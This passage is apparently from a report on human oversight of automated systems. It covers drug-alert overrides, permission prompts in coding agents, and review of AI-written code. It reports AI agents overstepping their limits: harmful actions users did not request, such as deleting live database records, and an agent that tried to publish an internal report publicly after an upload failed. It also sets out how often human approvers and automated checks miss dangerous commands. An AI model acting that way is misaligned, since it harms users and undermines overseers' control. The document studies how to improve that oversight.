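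These trials are consistent with the experiments on wrong all-clears, because a good enough checker can improve the overall result even though its mistakes become harder for people to catch. Suppose readers become 32 percentage points worse at catching the cancers an AI misses, as in the eye-tracking study. If the AI marks 90% of cancers, readers need to improve by only 3.6 points on those to catch more cancers overall. In the eye-tracking test set, the AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers, so readers would have needed to improve by about 17 points on the other 26.

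That balance can shift if people lose the habit of checking for themselves. Budzyń and colleagues, also in Sánchez's review, compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics began using it routinely. The doctors found growths in 28.4% of these patients before and 22.4% after. The study wasn't randomized, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. A hospital or a software team can watch for the same decline by having people judge a few cases each month without seeing the machine's result.

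## Approval in daily use: medical alerts and coding-agent prompts

Hospital prescribing systems and coding agents interrupt their users many times a day for months or years, so their logs record habits that short experiments miss.

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the system compares the order with the patient's allergies, test results and other drugs. If it finds a possible danger, it shows an alert, and the doctor either changes the order or overrides the alert. A coding agent asks its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, whether the action is harmless or dangerous.

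### How often doctors override alerts

Doctors override most drug alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined studies of alerts about harmful drug combinations and estimated an override rate of 79.8%. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that staff in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of drug alerts of all kinds. Inpatient orders there produced an average of 3.23 alerts per drug.

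An override is a mistake only if the alert deserved action, so these rates alone don't show rubber-stamping. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides. The share that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, depending on the kind of alert. The range was 63% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug-combination alerts.

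Each research team wrote its own criteria for an appropriate override, which may explain part of this spread. Reviewers on the same team agreed closely, but two teams that both studied prescriptions from 2009 to 2011 judged 12% and 68% of overrides of drug-combination alerts to be appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) reported the 68% figure, even though it sampled the clinicians with the highest override rates.

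Doctors who dismissed alerts could be right so often because many alerts are irrelevant. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers examined 382 alerts about drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. A doctor who dismissed all 382 unread would have been right 93% of the time but would have missed all 28 that mattered. *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms* reports that harm was even rarer in five Australian hospitals, where 200 of 37,229 potentially harmful drug combinations (0.5%) hurt a patient. In the cost-benefit model, this low probability of harm makes quick dismissal reasonable for the individual doctor.

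The rare mistakes can still be serious. All five studies in Poly and colleagues' review that looked for harm to patients reported more of it after inappropriate overrides. But only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured clinical outcomes.

### More reminders, fewer accepted

People often blame high override rates on alert fatigue, a loss of attention after too many alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for it. Clinicians may be overloaded, receiving too many uninformative alerts to pick out the useful ones, or desensitized, so that a particular alert loses its effect as they get used to it. A hospital would need to send fewer alerts to fix overload, but could treat desensitization by changing how an alert looks.

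The researchers used three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, covering 326,000 drug alerts and almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so the reminders are more informative.

Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats, meaning the same reminder about the same patient within a year, went with a 10% fall in acceptance. The number of patients or visits made no clear difference, so a heavy workload alone doesn't explain the result.

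Suppose each extra reminder causes the same 30% fall in the acceptance rate, and clinicians accept 20% of reminders when they receive two per visit. They would then accept 14% when they receive three and 9.8% when they receive four. The number accepted per visit would go from 0.40 to 0.42 and then down to 0.39, so the fourth reminder would lower the total. The typical clinician in the study received 3.2 reminders. But the study was observational. Although the researchers adjusted for patients' other illnesses, clinicians with more reminders may still have had more patients for whom the advice was unsuitable.

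Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% for those who first accepted it. A software team could therefore hide a warning once an approver has investigated and dismissed it, and show it again only if the underlying result changes.

Ancker and colleagues found little evidence of desensitization. They followed six new reminders, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder. Patients who came late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere.

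*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes an alert for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 60% to 66% of these alerts each year from 2020 to 2024. The published counts imply an acceptance rate of 96% for patients with no earlier record of such a painkiller and 40% for patients with one. Clinicians may have assumed that a drug the patient had already taken was safe, since "patient tolerated before" is one of the most common reasons doctors give for overriding an alert.

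Timing matters too. Hospital doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it for another reason. Most of the reminders in Ancker and colleagues' study also appeared at that moment, which may have lowered acceptance from the start.

### Ranking alerts by severity

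If too many unimportant alerts hide the important ones, ranking the alerts should help. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts at two academic hospitals that used the same service to detect dangerous drug combinations. One hospital displayed every alert the same way, while the other varied the display by severity and blocked the most dangerous orders.

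| Severity of alert | Accepted with ranking | Accepted without ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All alerts | 29% | 10% |

The 100% was inevitable because doctors could not continue with a blocked order. The second row is better evidence about ranking, since doctors at both hospitals could override moderately severe alerts. They accepted almost three times as many at the hospital where the system ranked them. But the hospitals may have differed in other ways, and the comparison doesn't show whether the additional acceptances were good decisions.

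*Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, a report from AONL, an American organisation of nurse leaders, describes a randomized trial in nine intensive care units that measured which drugs patients received. Staff gave 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations when the system alerted them only to those combinations. This is stronger evidence than a higher acceptance rate, because clicking "accept" does not by itself protect a patient.

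A hospital can keep less important alerts but display them without interrupting the doctor. Every study of these passive alerts reviewed in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reported benefits, but none was a randomized trial, and only interrupting alerts have support from such trials.

An interruptive alert aimed at one decision can help even if people read it quickly. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* compared prescriptions for sinus infections before and after clinics introduced an alert. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%, although prescribers took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge the alert. Supportive care for the same illness hardly changed, so a general improvement in treatment probably doesn't explain the rise.

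Organisations may keep poor alerts because they judge them by the wrong standard. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to safety incidents. An alert can meet that standard even if everyone ignores it. Clinicians instead judged alerts by whether they changed treatment and helped patients.

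### When the system blocks the order

People can still ignore most alerts when they are ranked, so a hospital may prefer to make the most important ones almost impossible to override. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe a trial of such an alert, which they had published with colleagues in 2010. The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients taking warfarin.

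The trial randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to the new alert or to standard practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them. The alert blocked the order unless the clinician phoned the pharmacy or entered one specific medical reason. The researchers counted a success if the clinician did not order the same drug again within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions when clinicians in the other group would have triggered an alert.

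The hospitals' ethics board was initially so confident in the alert that it questioned whether withholding it from half of the clinicians was ethical. It later stopped the trial early because three patients had waited one to three days for a drug they needed, and a fourth, who was critically ill, had not received an antibiotic to prevent infection. Their records showed no resulting harm, but clinicians had received the alert for only 52 patients. Strom and Schinnar concluded that it was unclear whether the alert's benefits outweighed its harm, because nobody had yet examined how many patients bled after receiving both drugs.

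The alert worked best in its first three months and then became steadily less effective, though the two groups still differed at the end. Ancker and colleagues saw no such decline with ordinary reminders. Clinicians may have learned ways around the block, but the trial did not establish why its effect weakened.

Blocking any release with an untested refund page would have caught the online shop's fault. But it could also delay an urgent security repair on a night when the refund check is broken. A team that uses a block needs someone available at any hour to lift it. The team also needs to count the delays the block causes, as the Philadelphia researchers did every month.

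### Permission prompts in coding agents

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives these figures to explain why the company decided in August to replace most of the prompts with an automated check.

The 97% may be reasonable, just as many overrides of drug alerts are. As Anthropic acknowledges, most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The 39% shows that people do refuse an agent's proposals, but they have more reasons to refuse a plan than a command that runs the tests. They may prefer another design or have thought of something to add. Users also see a plan before the work begins, when a wrong choice could waste hours, whereas prompts interrupt the work. In the cost-benefit model, both the chance of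 finding something to change and the loss from missing it are higher for a plan.

Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that people had left on.

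### A dangerous command among routine ones

To find out whether people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check.

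| | Testers | Automated check |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands blocked | 143 (13.6%) | 937 (89.0%) |
| Blocked by one but allowed by the other | 6 | 800 |

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The automated check was equally accurate throughout.

A second look by the testers would have added little to the check. Blocking every command that either the tester or the check refused would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the check also caught, but only 5% of the 116 that it missed.

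Anthropic sells the product that did best. The experiment probably understates how careful people are with their own work, because the testers used an environment built for the study, where a destroyed file or leaked password would not have harmed them. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The fall from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret because Anthropic does not state whether the research company chose at random when to show the dangerous command. If it did not, the testers who had answered 50 prompts by then may have been hastier from the start, and the difference would not measure fatigue.

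The experiment reports only how many dangerous commands each side blocked, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, supplies some of the missing information. In 10,000 real actions from the company's employees, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone dangerously beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 were found because an employee had refused the action, so people working on their own projects do sometimes catch such actions.

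The automated check also did better in real use, but this evidence is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Among sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database. Among those that used the automated check, 2.4% did. Users chose which mode to work in, so those who chose the automated check may have had different projects or habits. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so the percentages are not rates for ordinary use.

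### Automate the approvals or ask for larger decisions

Anthropic concludes that a machine should take over routine approvals. A person who stops one dangerous command in seven provides little protection, and the approval can falsely reassure everyone who later learns that a human authorised the action. In a blog post about the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) agrees that constant requests to click "OK" will not produce safe behaviour. But he notes that the automated check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's security results. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which limits the damage from a bad command even if no one catches it.

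Automation can also change how many actions there are to check, and Anthropic promotes longer stretches of unattended work as one of the benefits. The automated check missed 11% of the planted commands, while the testers missed 86%. If agents that no longer stop for permission took about eight times as many actions, with the same share of dangerous ones, about as many dangerous actions would get through as before.

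The other possible conclusion is that people should make fewer and larger decisions. Users could approve the plan, the final result and any action that is hard to undo, without being prompted for routine commands. The rejected plans suggest that people examine such proposals more critically, and the hospital studies suggest that removing unimportant interruptions helps people respond to the rest. This evidence is indirect. Anthropic did not plant dangerous steps in plans, so its data can't show whether people who reject 39% of plans would catch the dangerous ones.

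Approving a plan also cannot cover what an agent decides to do later. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public website. A plan to "upload the report" would have looked harmless. The automated check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

The two approaches therefore work better together than alone. In the shop, a developer could approve the agent's plan for rewriting the refund page, and an automated check could handle the hundreds of commands that follow. The agent would ask the developer again before changing the live customer database.

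Anthropic still recommends that people personally review an agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems customers depend on. Its earlier post describes replacing careful manual approval with the automated check as "arguably a regression". This advice assumes the review is careful. If the request to change a live database looks just like the last 50 prompts, the developer may click through it too. The hospital that ranked its drug alerts reduced this risk by making the severe ones look and behave differently.

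### What logs can and cannot show

A team can use its logs to measure how often people approve prompts, how long they take, and whether either figure varies over time or between people. If people approve prompts after the fiftieth in a session twice as fast as the first ten, the team has a good reason to reduce the number of prompts, even if no accident has happened.

Logs can't show whether an approval was right. The approval rate for Claude Code's prompts was 93% in Anthropic's earlier post and 97% in August. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have proposed fewer bad commands, or Anthropic may have changed which actions require permission.

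The category in a log also does not always describe what the person did. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 59.6% of these alerts, most often because they intended to measure the patient's blood pressure again. That may have been the best response, but it appears in the log as an override. In the Saudi hospitals, more than a third of overrides had no recorded reason.

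Sometimes the alert itself is faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant for doctors admitting patients to hospital that also appeared when outpatient doctors opened the record. The outpatient doctors were right to dismiss it, but their overrides would make the hospital's staff look inattentive.

Researchers who study alert fatigue seldom measure whether people responded correctly. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. They propose defining alert fatigue as a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other causes, but have not yet tested this measure. They also argue that fatigue is a likely cause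 if people override every type of alert at a similar rate, but that if people mostly override one type, they may be misjudging it or it may be poorly designed.

Someone has to examine individual decisions to measure appropriate responses. Each month, the shop could ask an uninvolved developer to reread a random sample of approved commands, with the logs and enough time to understand them. Even if 300 rereadings turn up no mistakes, the rule of three implies that the error rate could still be as high as about 1%, so the sample should include extra cases of the actions that could do the most damage.

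## Code review: experiments, company trials and surveys

Code reviewers often have the evidence on the same page as the summary. A developer who wants to change shared code submits a pull request, which shows the added and removed lines beside a description of the change. Automatic checks run on it, and one or more colleagues read the code, comment on it, and either approve the change or ask for revisions. Reviewers can therefore inspect the code even when the checks have passed. Researchers have studied how often they do so, and how their attention changes when an AI system has written the code or already reviewed it.

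### What a green status covers

Engineers at Meta submit tens of thousands of code changes a day. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes the automatic checks that run on each one. Linters examine the code without running it, build checks show whether it compiles, and tests run it. Unit tests cover one function at a time, integration tests cover several parts working together, and end-to-end tests imitate a user.

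Suppose a coding agent changes how the online shop calculates refunds on discounted orders. Every check passes, and the pull request shows a single green mark.

| Check | What the pass establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linter | The code breaks none of the linter's rules | The formula |
| Build | The program compiles | Anything it does when it runs |
| Unit test | The refund is correct for the orders in the test | Discounted orders, if the test has none |
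| Integration test | The refund code can send a request to a test version of the payment service | The real service may reject the request |
| End-to-end test | One simulated customer received a refund | A customer with two discount codes may receive too much |

Jarmak describes a reviewer who has passing tests and a short list of changed lines. The record may not show whether the tests exercised the relevant behaviour, or whether another run would give the same result. If the agent wrote both the code and the tests, it may have built the same misunderstanding into both, so a pass is weak evidence that the code is correct.

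A more useful status might read, "14 tests ran the changed lines. The agent wrote 5 of them. None uses a discounted order." The last sentence shows the reviewer which case to check.

### Starting from an AI system's review

Many teams now have a language model review each change before a person does. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects the person's review. The researchers planted 48 faults in short Java and Python programs. About seven in ten made the code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating part of it, and the rest made the program do something wrong.

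Twenty-nine developers wrote 72 reviews, split equally among three conditions. In the first, they had no AI review. In the second, they started from a review by GPT-4 and could keep, edit or delete its comments. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted fault. The researchers had written this review but told the developers that it came from an AI system.

| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
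|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues of any kind reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 had raised. Like a high approval rate, this figure is ambiguous, because most of the issues may have been valid. But GPT-4's additional issues were mostly minor. Two other developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and these issues averaged 1.6, compared with 2.2 for the planted faults. GPT-4 missed a serious fault in one program, which was meant to convert numbers to hexadecimal but used base 8 instead of base 16.

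The first row of the table is the most worrying because the developers added very little to GPT-4's reviews, which already contained 42% of the planted faults on average. Developers working alone found half of the faults. If they had also found half of the 58% that GPT-4 missed, they would have reported about 71% in total, but they reported 50%. GPT-4 may have found the easy faults that people would have found anyway, which would explain part of the shortfall.

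The rest probably comes from where people looked. Developers who started from an AI review mostly commented on the places it had flagged, while those without one commented on a wider range of lines. In one program, three reviewers working without an AI review raised eight issues in places where neither of the other two had commented, compared with three such issues among three reviewers who started from GPT-4's review. This matters for teams that require two approvals, because two people who start from the same AI review are less independent.

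Starting from an AI review did not save time. Reviewers took longer on average with one, though the difference was not significant. Even with the complete review, they had to read and understand the comments and check them against the code.

The experiment was small, with 24 reviews per condition and programs of at most 528 lines. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a current one would probably find more of the faults. The complete review gives some idea of the effect of a better reviewer, since people using it reported all the planted faults and still saved no time. But that review contained no mistakes and listed every planted fault, so people lost little by trusting it. A review that is good enough for people to trust but misses one serious fault is more dangerous, and this condition did not test such a review.

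Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI review only after the reviewer has submitted their own comments. This resembles the cognitive forcing designs that made people answer before seeing the machine's answer. It does not save time, but the reviewer still searches the code separately from the AI, which is why a second reviewer is useful.

### File order, earlier comments and checklists

Reviewers' attention also depends on details of the page that have nothing to do with AI. Tufano and colleagues summarize several earlier experiments on this. Fregnan and colleagues (2022) varied the order in which 106 practitioners and students saw the files in a code change. Participants were more likely to find a bug in a file they inspected early.

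A team can use this result with very little effort. If the shop's review page lists files alphabetically, the refund calculation may come after a dozen files of images and translations. A program could instead move the files that handle money, or the changed lines that no test ran, to the top. The files at the end would then get less attention, so the ranking needs to reflect risk and not just size.

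Spadini and colleagues (2020) studied 85 people, some of whom saw existing review comments before they began. The comments helped them find specific types of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked. The form of the comments may explain why Tufano and colleagues found that attention narrowed instead. A comment such as "This value could be missing" may lead a reader to look for other missing values throughout the change, whereas a list of ten flagged lines gives the reader a natural point to stop after inspecting those ten. AI reviews may therefore do less harm if they name a few kinds of risk to look for, although neither experiment compared the two forms.

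Checklists probably involve a similar trade-off. A reviewer with the item "Check refunds on discounted orders" is unlikely to forget those refunds, but may look less hard for problems that aren't listed. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, students who often saw one planted letter got no better at finding a different one. A team could reduce this risk by tailoring the items to each change and including one open question, such as "What could go wrong here that no test covers?"

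Better information may help reviewers more than encouragement does. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hanam and colleagues gave developers a tool that traced which parts of a program a change would affect. The developers reviewed faster and found more bugs with the tool, although only 11 people took part. Khandelwal and colleagues gave 183 students review tools with game-like features, but these features did not improve the quality of the students' reviews.

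### Complex code and the "AI" label

If people approve bad code because they trust AI too much, labelling the code as AI-written should change their decisions. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 385 developers. Each reviewed a change that included a suggested revision, a few lines of replacement code that a reviewer can accept or reject with one click. The researchers varied whether the revision was correct, whether the code was simple or complex, and whether the revision was labelled as written by a person or an AI system.

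Developers accepted significantly more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, and there was no evidence that it changed the effect of complexity.

The cost-benefit model of looking predicts that reviewers will be more inclined to accept a suggestion when the code is complex, whoever wrote it, because complex code takes longer to check and checking it is less likely to reveal the fault. Splitting a large change into smaller ones could make each part quicker to check and its faults easier to find, which a warning that "AI wrote this code" does not do.

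Earlier evidence on labels is mixed. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes two smaller experiments. In the first, 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when the label named a machine as the author (Huang, Leach and colleagues, 2020). In the second, which had 28 students, those who knew a language model had written the code put more effort into certain kinds of checking and repaired it better (Tang, Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024). The students in the second experiment had to fix the code, so they had to understand it anyway. Reviewers can approve code they don't understand, which may be why a label made less difference in the larger experiment.

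### Meta's trials of visible patches

At Meta, an AI system responds to many of reviewers' comments by writing a patch, a small piece of code meant to fix the problem. Maddila and colleagues ran two randomized trials in late 2024 to test whether these patches slowed reviews. In the first, reviewers saw the patches in full. In the second, the person who wrote the change still saw them in full, but reviewers saw them collapsed and could open them. Each trial compared its display with a control that had no AI patches.

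| Change compared with no AI patches | Patches visible to reviewers | Patches collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time the change spent in review | +5.5% (p = 0.029) | +0.4% (p = 0.86) |
| Time reviewers spent looking at it | +6.7% (p < 0.001) | +1.2% (p = 0.66) |
| Total time until the review closed | +3.0% (p = 0.095) | +0.3% (p = 0.67) |

Meta withdrew the first design and kept the second. However, the evidence that collapsing the patches solved the problem is weaker than it looks. The p-value from the second trial implies a 95% interval of about −4% to +7% for the change in viewing time, which includes an increase as large as the first trial's. The two trials also ran in different weeks, so the comparison between them was not randomized.

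Engineers said they felt obliged to vet every visible patch before approving the change. Maddila and colleagues regard this burden as the author's. The acceptance figures partly support them. Authors applied only about one in five of the patches they saw, so reviewers spent time checking many that were never used. Authors also applied patches at about the same rate in both trials, which suggests that reviewers' vetting did not prevent many patches from being applied.

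But some of the extra time may have gone to useful scrutiny. The patches were new code, and if the reviewer didn't check them, the only person who did may have been an author who wanted to finish the change. Meta's system displayed any patch that passed the automatic checks, which can miss faults, as the checks behind any green status can. The trials measured time and acceptance but not the faults that reached the final code, so they can't show whether seeing the patches led reviewers to catch more faults.

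Review time is an incomplete measure of a display's safety, because a page that hid every failed test would also shorten reviews. A team running such a trial could plant a few faulty patches and count how many pass review under each design. It could also show reviewers only the patches the author has applied. At Meta's rates, that would leave about a fifth as many to check.

### What reviewers say they require

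Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 AI-written pull requests. Each person answered the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes.

| Answer | For human-written changes | For AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Initial trust in the code is high or very high | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Own reasoning through the critical cases is what most often justifies approval | 28.5% | 55.2% |
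| Tests of the risky behaviour are what most often justify approval | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Would approve despite a remaining doubt, and record it | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Would block the change until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |

By these accounts, reviewers rely less on a green status when an AI system has written the code. Only 15.0% of survey respondents, when asked how they verify complicated logic, said they trust AI output if the tests pass. More people said they run or inspect the tests themselves for AI-written changes (65.0%) than for human-written ones (52.1%). One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

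Respondents also gave practical reasons for wanting more evidence. Of the 158 who explained why AI-written changes are harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, 29.1% mentioned code that looks right but isn't, and 29.7% said it can be unclear who is accountable for the code or can answer questions about it. A passing test resolves none of these doubts unless its writer considered the project's unwritten rules.

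More people named their own reasoning as the deciding evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones, but fewer said they step through the code in their heads (46.2%, compared with 56.4% for human-written changes). They may reason in other ways, such as trying out unusual cases on their own computers. The survey asked about both kinds of change, which may also have led people to exaggerate the contrast, though about half gave the same main reason for approving either kind.

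Some projects have turned similar standards into rules. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on a survey of 239 practitioners, cites Hora and Robbes's study of 1,000 of the most popular GitHub projects. Only 118 had a policy on AI contributions, and 74% of those policies required human involvement.

### Worries about shallower review

Reviewers may not have time to meet these standards. In the summer of 2026, Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and interviewed 24 developers, most of them with heavy review loads (*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 2026). The interviewees said that pull requests had become larger and more numerous, and that authors took less responsibility for what they submitted. They said this could tire reviewers and lead to shallow or skipped reviews.

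In the survey, 71% of respondents agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns, such as the design and purpose of a change, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this shift because AI reviewers could deal with the small problems. That division of work is sensible only if the automatic checks catch those problems, because the human reviewer is no longer looking for errors such as a wrong number in the refund formula.

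Respondents who used AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes than those who did not. This is only a correlation, and the developers with the most to review may have been the most likely to adopt it. Respondents rated two other kinds of remedy as most helpful, namely support from the organisation, such as help writing down the unwritten knowledge that AI tools lack, and having authors and tools do more of the checking before a colleague sees the change. Only about 9% of those invited took the survey, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

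### What repositories record

Public repositories record who commented on a pull request and who merged it into the shared code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, used these records to examine 33,596 pull requests by coding agents. They found that 61.4% had no recorded review. Many of the others had comments only from AI reviewers, so about 84% of all the pull requests had no recorded human participation.

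This looks very different from the survey answers. But Duma and colleagues also compared agent-written and human-written changes in projects that had both, and most of the contrast disappears in that comparison. The percentages in this table are calculated from their published counts.

| | Agent-written, all projects | Agent-written, projects with both kinds | Human-written, projects with both kinds |
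|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Comments from AI reviewers only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one person took part | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Within these projects, people took part in reviewing agent-written changes about as often as human-written ones. The very low overall figure is therefore probably due more to the projects that use agents heavily than to how reviewers treat an agent's code. The sample also includes unmerged pull requests, which do no harm if they go unreviewed because they never enter the product.

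About 34% of people's comments on agent-written changes were commands to an AI agent or another automatic tool, such as an instruction to fix a failed test, compared with 6% on human-written changes. The remaining comments include both detailed criticism and one-word replies such as "thanks". Counting human comments therefore overstates how much of an agent's code people evaluated.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers both outcomes, but its figures on human involvement come only from merged changes. The researchers inspected 364 merged agent-written pull requests by hand and found that 79% showed no exchange of feedback and no correction by the reviewer. Such involvement was visible in 59% of the changes by GitHub Copilot, but in only one of 167 by OpenAI's Codex. Some developers may correct an agent's work in a private session before opening the pull request,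 which would leave no public trace.

Most of these changes were merged without anyone publicly asking for an improvement. It's impossible to tell from the records how many were rubber-stamped, because a reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing to change can leave the same record as one who clicks "approve" at once.

### Whether review is weakening

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, report a more encouraging trend. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written changes in their sample had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the roughly 14% typical of human-written changes.

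This result depends on who counts as a reviewer. In the same data, 40.1% of agent-written changes were examined only by the developer who had started the agent, while 21.5% of human-written changes were examined only by the developer who wrote them. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if that developer counts as the author. Duma and colleagues found no human participation in 69% of human-written pull requests, compared with 14% in Agarwal and colleagues' study. Different definitions probably explain much of that gap too.

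The second definition is more useful if the approval is meant to add protection, because a developer who forgot discounted orders when writing the agent's instructions is likely to forget them again when reading the result.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracks 400 people across 11,429 reviews of agent-written changes. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the effort they put into comments on particular lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient overall. The typical size of the agents' changes stayed the same.

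Approval rates could also rise because agents improve over time. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) tested this by controlling for the date of each review. Approval still rose with a reviewer's experience, and the date itself made almost no difference. About 65% of reviewers followed this pattern. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks an agent does well and assigned it more of those, in which case more approvals would be justified. Neither study measured how many of the approved changes contained faults.

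The trend that Agarwal and colleagues report and this habituation could both be real, although they present the trend as the opposite. More agent-written changes may receive a review while each review becomes less thorough. A company that tracked only the share of changes with a human approval would then see steady improvement.

There is also some evidence that people scrutinize AI-generated code more closely. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code. This figure excludes changes that people approved without discussion.

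### Stated and observed standards

There are several possible reasons why the survey answers describe demanding reviews while the records are sparse. The people who answer a survey about careful review may be more careful than those who merge without comment. Reviewers also reason through critical cases in their heads, which may leave no record. And people may sincerely describe a standard that they apply to important changes but drop when they are busy. Similarly, the pilots who shut down an engine on a false fire warning had written that the warning alone was not enough.

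The evidence doesn't establish how much each explanation contributes, because the surveys and the repository studies covered different people. A team can compare what its own reviewers say with what they do. It could first ask them what they require before approving an agent's change, then check whether they opened the test files, ran the code or asked a question on the last 50 such changes. Reviewers may also reason through a change without leaving a record. To check for that, the team could plant a few faults that the tests miss but that anyone who worked through the critical cases would find. In the shop, one such fault could be a refund that is correct for every order except those with two discount codes.

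## What decision-makers were shown: accident inquiries and AI safety reports

Approvers rarely leave a record of what they read before a decision, but after a major accident, investigators collect the slides, transcripts and test reports, and can trace a result from the check to the person who acted on it. This section covers investigations of the loss of a space shuttle, the loss of a military aircraft and a faulty security update. In all three cases, people relied on checks that had not ruled out the fault that caused the failure. AI developers' safety reports can have similar gaps.

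### Columbia: how an alarm became "no issue"

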